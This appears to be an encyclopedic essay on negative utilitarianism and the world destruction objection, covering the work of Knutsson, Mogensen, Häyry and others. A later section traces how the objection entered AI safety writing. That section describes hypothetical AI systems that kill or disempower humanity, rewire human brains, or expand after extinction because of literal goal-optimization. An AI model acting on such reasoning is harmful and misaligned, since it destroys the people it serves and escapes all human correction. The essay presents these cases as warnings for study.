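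Vinding says that critics and defenders dispute whether negative utilitarianism would in practice recommend destroying the world. He adds, much as Wolf had, that someone can give suffering special priority and still hold other values that forbid destroying the world, but this does not answer the objection to strong negative utilitarianism. He also objects that classical utilitarianism implies that creating any amount of extreme suffering would be a net benefit if it made enough very happy individuals even happier.

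### Knutsson's comparison

Knutsson developed this reply systematically in his 2019 paper. He argues that the world destruction argument gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, because there are equally good arguments of the same kind against the classical view. He does not try to show that the world destruction argument fails.

He states classical utilitarianism in the same form as the negative theory: an act is right if and only if the sum of positive minus negative well-being that results is at least as great as that from any other available act. He then collects five arguments, the first two against the negative theory and the others against the classical one:

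- *Elimination*: Smart's case, or the same case with all sentient beings on Earth.
- *Paradise with Suffering*: the case in Pearce's pinprick argument.
- *Traditional Utilitarian Elimination*: the future would contain more suffering than happiness, and someone can painlessly end it.
- *Suboptimal Earth*: someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, and total well-being would become greater, perhaps only slightly.
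- *Suboptimal Paradise*: nobody suffers at all, but someone can kill everyone and put beings with a little more total well-being in their place.

In each case, the theory being criticized implies that the killing would be right. The last case is the classical counterpart of the pinprick argument and is just as uncomfortable. It also raises some difficulty for negative utilitarianism. Killing everyone in a paradise without suffering and sparing them both leave zero suffering, so by Knutsson's criterion either would be right.

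Suppose that leaving the world alone would yield 70 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and that killing and replacing everyone would yield 200 and 100. Using Smart's weapon, which replaces nobody, would yield zero of each. The table gives each theory's score for the three options, with the best in bold.

| | Leave the world alone | Kill and replace everyone | Kill everyone, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
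| Happiness / suffering | 70 / 30 | 200 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Classical utilitarianism | +40 | **+100** | 0 |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | −30 | −100 | **0** |
| Weak version, suffering counts double | **+10** | 0 | 0 |

If the only alternative to leaving the world alone is replacement, classical utilitarianism requires killing everyone and negative utilitarianism forbids it. If the only alternative is Smart's weapon, these requirements are reversed. If all three options are available, both theories require the death of everyone now alive and disagree only about what should come afterwards. With these numbers, a weak negative utilitarianism that gives suffering twice the weight of happiness implies that humanity should be spared, as would any weight between about 1.9 and 2.3, but other numbers would give other results.

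Knutsson next considers three defences that utilitarians have used in smaller cases, such as the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. One is that the killing is less objectionable than it looks. He thinks this helps the negative utilitarian more than the classical utilitarian, because killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to hurt others, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Killing people to make room for happier ones can't be excused in this way. But the animal is killed for its own sake and the person the officer shoots is a threat, whereas most of the people Smart's ruler kills are neither asking to die nor about to harm anyone.

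Knutsson also argues that the loss would be small, because sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged egg-laying hens −8 and −7, but disagreed widely about chickens raised for meat, one of the most numerous farm animals, giving them 3 and −8. If Knutsson is right about the world as a whole, a classical utilitarian who counts animals may have to use the weapon too.

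Finally, Knutsson believes that positive well-being does not exist. He thinks a so-called pleasant experience is only one with less discomfort than usual. If he is right, happiness is always zero, so maximizing happiness minus suffering is the same as minimizing suffering, and the same acts satisfy both criteria.

Another defence is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson lists considerations on both sides and does not find either side clearly stronger. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, with nobody left to help them. If humans survive, they might spread suffering through space, or reduce it there. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed everyone would be extremely difficult to make. Destruction is therefore not obviously easier than replacement, and advanced AI complicates both. Negative and classical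 utilitarians also have tactical reasons to cooperate with people who want to live.

The third defence, that good agents follow firm rules instead of calculating, helps the classical theory no more than the negative one.

### Objections to the parity claim

A classical utilitarian can answer that classical utilitarianism requires destroying the world in fewer scenarios. It does so only if a better replacement is available or the future would contain more suffering than happiness, while negative utilitarianism requires destroying Smart's world if there would be any future suffering at all. Knutsson replies that "fewer" has no clear meaning here, because nobody has said how to count possible scenarios. But we don't need to count them if the only choice is between leaving the world alone and destroying it without replacement. Any world with more suffering than happiness contains some suffering,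 so the negative utilitarian has a duty to destroy every world that the classical utilitarian does, and many others. Each theory sometimes requires a killing that the other forbids, but only when replacement is possible. Smart was therefore right about how the theories differ in his own example, but not about how they differ on killing in general.

Parity also does not make either theory plausible, since someone who finds both verdicts monstrous can reject both theories. Knutsson says his argument extends to some other views, such as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. It does not apply to critics who think killing people wrongs them whatever the totals of happiness and suffering, and those critics can consistently use Smart's example.

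In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, whether they would accept Suboptimal Earth. Some said they would. One argued that killing and replacing people loses nothing if only experience matters and personal identity does not, and that our contrary intuitions evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

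Another participant, who was sympathetic to consequentialism but not a utilitarian, called it absurd to deny existing people even one galaxy out of billions for a tiny proportional gain. He thought utilitarians would do better to commit in advance to not doing such things, because other people would then have reason to cooperate with them. He also thought negative utilitarianism was in a worse position, since it gives no weight to the lives that almost everyone else values. Knutsson replied that the benefits of cooperation might disappear for a dictator powerful enough to ignore what others wanted. The discussion did not settle the practical question, but some utilitarians in it accepted the replacement argument's conclusion and kept the theory.

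### Pessimists and an asteroid

According to Knutsson, J. J. C. Smart was wrong to say that a classical utilitarian would have to share Schopenhauer's pessimism to be a world exploder. Nothing close to that pessimism is necessary, since beings alive now need not be more miserable than happy. If 99 people each have one unit more happiness than suffering, and one person has 100 units more suffering than happiness, the total is −1 even though almost everyone is happy. A world can also be happy now but have a terrible future, or be happy throughout but still be worse than the world that would replace it.

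*Pessimism about the Future*, an Oxford paper, asks how much pessimism is reasonable. It imagines that an asteroid is about to destroy all sentient life on Earth and release gases that will stop such life from evolving again, which rules out Watkins's reply about the slime. Considering only pleasure and pain, optimists think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good, and agnostics are unsure. The paper argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two views, but not that it is correct.

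The case for pessimism relies on a single hour of torture by electric shock. According to the paper, it is as reasonable to think that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance that hour as to think that some amount could. Most people who believe enough pleasure could counterbalance it have never been tortured, and those who have may not remember how bad it was. The Victorian writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered excruciating pain from a tumour, wrote that a few hours after an attack she could not picture the sensation any better than a healthy person could.

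Ord's essay contains the main objection. Suppose there is a long series of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each step makes the pain only a finite number of times less bad, then agony is only a finite number of times worse than a pinprick. Enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so enough can outweigh agony. Anyone who denies this has to say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable difference is infinitely important. *Pessimism about the Future* replies with an analogy to baldness. We know that a man with a smooth scalp is bald and a hairy one is not, without knowing which hair makes the difference. Likewise, we can know that an hour of torture is agonizing and an hour with a hangnail is not. This is a fair reply to the demand for an exact threshold, but it doesn't address Ord's worry. On this view, the fate of the world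 could depend on whether a borderline pain is agony, whereas little depends on whether a borderline man is bald.

According to the paper, a utilitarian who accepts the pessimistic judgement should apparently let the asteroid hit. But that person has given up classical utilitarianism for lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart's claim that optimists about the future have nothing to fear from classical utilitarianism is still wrong because of replacement, but the asteroid case does not refute it.

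### A theory of needs

Häyry's revision of negative utilitarianism still gives no weight to happiness. It counts the frustration of two fundamental needs, the need to avoid suffering and the need of autonomous beings to run their own lives, and treats them as independent and equally serious.

He determines what duties there are by asking whether something frustrates a fundamental need and whether those affected accept it. If they accept it, nobody has a duty to intervene. If they do not, they should help themselves where they can, and others have a provisional duty to help where they cannot. If helping would frustrate somebody else's fundamental needs, he defers the case for fuller ethical analysis.

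Häyry then considers a person who could make humankind vanish by pressing a Big Red Button. He argues that this person has no duty to press it, because humankind can choose to accept the further suffering that continued existence will bring. In his view, dissenters may end their own lives but not other people's. If everyone agreed to die out, doing so would be prudent but still not a duty. He also extends some protection to animals, since their instinct to survive may be a kind of autonomous will.

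Like Wolf's rights, the extra need would not save humanity if thwarted autonomy were only one more bad thing to minimize. Humanity is saved by the rule that stops the calculation when needs conflict, and Häyry acknowledges that classical utilitarianism has no constraint of this kind. He also treats humankind as one agent that can accept suffering on behalf of its members, which does little for those who suffer most and never agreed to it.

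Karim Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, considers Häyry's reform unnecessary. He argues that suffering has always included the distress of losing one's autonomy, and that a loss nobody notices harms nobody. He imagines a scientist who uses a particle collider to create a black hole that swallows the Earth in a thousandth of a second. No one has time to feel anything and no one is left with a thwarted wish, so no one is worse off. Akerma accepts the consequence that killing one person in a robbery is more reprehensible than abolishing the human race, though he calls it "grotesquely counterintuitive". He says he would not press the button himself, partly for fear that it might not work. His criticism is consistent, but it amounts to accepting Smart's conclusion, and a reader who rejects that conclusion has a reason to want some reform like Häyry's.

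### Mogensen's derivation

Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (working paper 2022, journal article 2024) shows that the lexical threshold is hard to avoid even for people with no sympathy for negative utilitarianism, because it follows from premises that many of them already hold. His version concerns which populations are better, not which acts are right. In his version, some lives are so full of torment that adding even one makes things worse, however many wonderful lives come with it.

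The argument, slightly simplified, goes as follows:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say *m*, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. (This is a premise.)
2. Therefore a single tortured life is worse than any number of those barely bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than *k* barely bad ones, two would be no worse than 2*k*, and *m* would be no worse than *m* × *k*, which contradicts step 1.
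3. For any group of good lives, however large and however happy, there is some number *n* of barely bad lives such that adding both makes the world worse. (This is the other premise.)
4. One tortured life is worse than those *n* barely bad lives, so adding the good lives together with one tortured life also makes the world worse.

The steps rely on three structural principles: any two populations can be ranked, the ranking is transitive, and people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

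The conclusion seems to favour extinction, because someone in the future will almost certainly live a tortured life. Mogensen says a defender could soften this by setting the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, or by finding reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which population is best. He expects many readers to want to reject a premise instead, so he works out the drawbacks of rejecting each one.

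Giving up the structural principles achieves little. Mogensen cannot take abandoning transitivity seriously. If unaffected people mattered, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to have children today. If some populations are not comparable, a weaker conclusion still follows, that good lives cannot compensate for some larger number of tortured ones. That number might be ten billion, far fewer than the 10^28 future people expected on one estimate.

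Rejecting the premise in step 3 means holding that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of barely bad ones. Mogensen finds this option more promising, and it also affects how we judge the actual world. There are perhaps 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish, and many wild animals die soon after birth. If most such lives are barely bad, together they could outweigh everything good in human life, unless the best human lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives can outweigh them.

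A classical utilitarian accepts the structural principles and step 3, and so has to deny step 1. If a tortured life scores −1,000 and a barely bad one −1, then a world of more than ten trillion people whose lives are almost worth living is worse than a world of ten billion people in lifelong agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Many find it very hard to believe, but a classical utilitarian who wants to avoid the lexical threshold has to accept it.

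## Artificial intelligence and human extinction, 2010 to 2026

In writing on artificial intelligence, the ruler in R. N. Smart's example became a machine. Many students have met this version in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage from the third edition (2010) and says that 1,200 universities use the book. Near the end of the book, Russell and Norvig list six risks of AI. They give the first five, such as job losses, a paragraph or two each, and spend three and a half pages on the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

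This could happen, for example, if the designers give the machine the wrong utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. Russell and Norvig give the example of a utility function meant to minimize human suffering. They write that people will always find a way to suffer, "even in paradise", so the machine's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible, since no one would then be left to suffer.

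The formula favors haste because it adds up a score for each period of time. Suppose a year with humans in it scores −30 and a year without them scores 0. Ten more years of humanity then lower the total by 300 points, and the machine can never make up the loss, because no year can score above zero. The killing doesn't have to be painless either. If it caused 50 points of suffering, that would still be less than the 60 points from two more years of ordinary life.

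Russell and Norvig used their example to warn about a design mistake, not to refute a moral theory. Two years later, two other writers connected it to Smart's example.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, they argued that nobody had yet found a moral theory that would be safe to build into an extremely powerful machine. They wrote that a machine with the final goal of minimizing human suffering would apparently find a way to kill all humans painlessly. They cited both Smart and the textbook.

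To explain the danger, they imagined a genie that appears and promises to return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it adopts the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told. Its two dangerous properties are "superpower", the ability to reshape reality by methods nobody expects, and "literalness", the tendency to follow precise rules without the common sense people rely on when they instruct each other.

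Smart had to stipulate a weapon that kills everyone painlessly and a ruler who acts on one principle alone. The genie's superpower provides the weapon, and its literalness makes it a more convincing ruler of this kind than any human being, who would also have friends, fears and a horror of killing. Popper's other two principles would restrain the genie only if someone had included them. The genie also weakens the practical replies to Smart. Pearce's point that nobody could carry out the extinction painlessly applies to people, but not to a machine that is assumed to be able to do so.

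Killing everyone is not the only way to reduce suffering to zero, though. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine told to satisfy human desires might rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground. A machine that could do this could presumably also remove the capacity to suffer and leave everybody alive. Its formula would score that outcome the same as extinction, with no extra weight for survival, so the machine would kill people only if that were quicker or more reliable.

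The machine's goal also covers only human suffering, whereas negative utilitarians usually count animals and any other beings that can suffer. That goal would give it no reason to help animals or to avoid creating digital minds in agony. A machine that minimized all suffering would still have suffering to reduce after the last human had died.

Muehlhauser and Helm raise a similar objection to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. A machine told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Rules are not safe either, because they can conflict or fail to cover a situation. A machine that must never harm humans has no permissible option if everything it could do, including doing nothing, harms somebody. Their objection applies to giving such a machine any existing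 moral theory, and they recommend theories based on what people would ideally prefer.

In the pleasure case, Knutsson writes, an AI with roughly classical utilitarian values might use up the resources that people now alive need, or use their bodies as raw material for happier beings. This is a version of the replacement argument in which an AI does the killing. Some utilitarians like the idea of replacement, though not of killing. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that humans should step aside for beings who could live far better lives, and he pictures a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Knutsson knows of no passage where Tännsjö favours killing anyone to bring this about.

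### How developers specify values in 2026

The leading developers do not give their models a single moral theory to maximize. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organizes the company's guidance for its models around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and showing care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), limiting harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and a chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

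Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, which explicitly rules out the act in Smart's example. Anthropic notes that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the constitution.

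Both documents resemble Popper's note more than Smart's version of it, because they place several principles side by side. Smart thought that anyone serious about minimizing suffering would let that duty override the others, which a firm limit is meant to prevent. OpenAI also asks its models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a case, rather than read them literally. But the documents describe what the developers want, and training may fail to produce it. The machine that minimizes suffering by killing everyone is a poor description of what developers are trying to build, but it now serves as a warning about that kind of failure.

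### A benevolent machine

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagined how a machine could reach Smart's conclusion without any mistake in its programming. His superintelligence respects human interests and understands ethics better than people do. It starts from one of our own values, the happiness of all sentient beings, but discovers that biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience, and that they have evolved not to recognize this. It also notices the intuition Popper relied on, that helping someone who suffers is more urgent than making a happy person happier, and infers that minimizing suffering is a still higher value. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

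Metzinger says people would not accept this because of what he calls "existence bias", the tendency to do almost anything to go on living, whether or not it is good for them. He expects that humanity would declare war on such a machine.

Metzinger says the scenario is "not a prediction" and does not assign it a probability. It also differs from Smart's in the means. Anti-natalists think that coming into existence is bad and that people should stop having children, but Metzinger points out that they generally do not call for killing those already alive. He imagines the machine trying to persuade us and leaves open what it would do if persuasion failed.

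The argument depends on the claim that lives contain more suffering than those living them notice. Metzinger admits that this may be false, or that meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology could make it false for humans. The machine might redesign our brains so that our lives were worth living, though wild animals would go on suffering. The step from "nobody suffers from not existing" to "non-existence is best" can also be challenged. A classical utilitarian will agree that the unborn do not suffer, but say that the happiness they would have had still counts.

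In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the machine's conclusion depends on its makers' choices, because there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If it learns people's values from what they choose, it will never find that they have an existence bias, because they choose to live. It could instead work out what people would want if they were wiser and more consistent, but there are many ways to do that, and they lead to different answers. A machine whose ethics nearly everyone rejected might therefore have discovered a human blind spot or only applied its makers' definition of ethics. Gloor also thinks that looking only at experience leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

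### Why suffering-focused writers oppose extinction by AI

Gloor thinks reducing suffering is extremely important. He writes in suffering-focused ethics, the family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. He and some other writers in this field worry more about a future in which many beings suffer terribly than about an empty one.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They start from the idea that some fates are worse than death. Many hospital patients with severe illnesses, for instance, say that being unable to get out of bed is worse than death. A civilization might likewise suffer a fate worse than extinction. By one published estimate, a single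 star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them lived in agony, 10^16 minds would be suffering, more than a million times the present human population.

They distinguish three kinds of outcome, which can overlap. In an astronomical suffering outcome, the miserable may be a small minority of an enormous population. In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones over the whole of history. A classical utilitarian might accept the first two if they made even more happiness possible, but never the third. Someone who gives suffering priority may prefer extinction to any of them.

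People with different values would disagree about a measure that made extinction less likely but astronomical suffering more likely. Sotala and Gloor propose that such people work together on measures that reduce one risk without raising the other, or that reduce both. Some work on AI safety may do this, since a superintelligence could cause such suffering or prevent it.

These risks also affect the machine version of Smart's argument. His weapon would leave nobody to suffer, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. Knutsson, following the suffering-focused writer Brian Tomasik, argues that such an AI might spread beyond Earth to gather resources for its goals and create vastly more sentient beings in the process. Extinction by AI would then reduce suffering only if those beings suffered less in total than humans and their descendants would have. Knutsson sees this as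 a reason to think a negative utilitarian would not want AI to kill everyone, though he grants that someone confident enough about an AI's values could conclude otherwise.

Another reason Pearce gives for negative utilitarians to want humanity to survive is that only humans or superintelligent successors could end the suffering of wild animals or take responsibility for the rest of the accessible universe.

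The remaining reason is cooperation. A negative utilitarian who tried to destroy humanity would attack something nearly everybody values, while hardly anybody opposes many other ways to reduce suffering. Knutsson reports Tomasik's view that compromise improves a person's chances of achieving at least their most important goals. Gloor wants plans for a future with AI to have the broadest possible support, involve comparatively little suffering and include safeguards against catastrophic failure. He thinks the need for broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism. He also thinks it would be uncooperative to object to the muscle aches and moments of fear that some people want to keep in their utopia because they enjoy rock climbing. Under the pinprick argument, a strong negative utilitarian has to count those aches against the whole utopia.

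A more exotic version of the cooperation argument assumes a non-causal decision theory, on which people should treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose elsewhere. If the universe is large enough, many agents may face choices like ours. Someone who overrides other people's values should then expect more of those agents to do the same, perhaps to values that person cares about. Knutsson notes that this argument helps classical utilitarians as much as it helps negative utilitarians.

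Most of these arguments depend on uncertain forecasts. The argument about AI after extinction assumes that the AI would expand and create minds that could suffer. Pearce's assumes that humans would use their power to help animals, but they might instead spread suffering animals to other planets. The exotic version of the cooperation argument depends on a very large universe and a disputed theory of choice. The ordinary version depends least on the distant future, since anyone can see now that most people want to live. But it assumes an agent who needs other people's goodwill, and neither Smart's ruler nor the Golem Genie does. All of these are practical replies, so a strong negative utilitarian who knew that nothing would follow extinction would still have the duty Smart described.

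### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether extinction caused by AI would be bad depends partly on whether we are judging the process of going extinct, which may involve terror and billions of early deaths, or the condition afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or killed people against their will. Views of the condition afterwards fall into three groups.

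On the first view, whether extinction is bad depends only on how it happens. If an AI persuaded everyone by honest argument not to have children, and humanity died out over 120 years, nothing bad would have happened. If it killed everyone instantly and without warning, the verdict would depend on whether a painless death harms the person who dies. On the second view, extinction also destroys other things of value, such as future happiness, art, science or the only moral agents in the universe, so even voluntary extinction would be a disaster. Sidgwick held this view and called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime.

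On the third view, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Strong negative utilitarians hold this view if they think human lives add to the total of suffering, but they are unusual in having no separate objection to painless killing. Almost nobody else who thinks extinction would be better endorses killing. The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group, rejects any method that causes suffering or shortens lives. A few fringe radicals do call for killing. Most of the others would consider it terrible for an AI to kill everyone, even though they think the empty world afterwards would be better than ours.

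Smart's example is therefore directed at people who believe both that an empty world would be better and that only outcomes matter. It does not refute the first belief.

### Why it became the standard objection

Russell and Norvig put their version of the argument in a textbook for AI students, and Muehlhauser and Helm cited it alongside Smart's article. By 2015 the argument had reached the Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl, an American student competition, in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper's case *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Ord had used the argument in his 2013 essay, and Knutsson names seven other philosophers who have endorsed it, including Tännsjö. Knutsson also finds it in applied work on psychiatric ethics and global catastrophic risk.

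We can only infer why Smart's argument appealed to people who write about AI. The most likely reason is that it applies so well to a machine that pursues its goal literally. A designer has to state the goal exactly, and a kind person might choose "minimize suffering", but the most effective way to achieve that goal is obviously to kill everyone. In ethics, a defender of negative utilitarianism can say that the world-exploder is too fanciful to count. That defence is harder to accept when someone might build such a machine.

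But a machine told to maximize pleasure illustrates the danger of literal optimization just as well, and Muehlhauser and Helm discussed that example first. The fit between negative utilitarianism and a literal optimizer therefore cannot alone explain why the objection became attached to negative utilitarianism in particular. Part of the explanation may be that a machine told to minimize suffering would kill everyone, which is what these writers most fear from AI, and that "no humans, no suffering" is much easier to remember than a universe full of tiny minds feeling pleasure.
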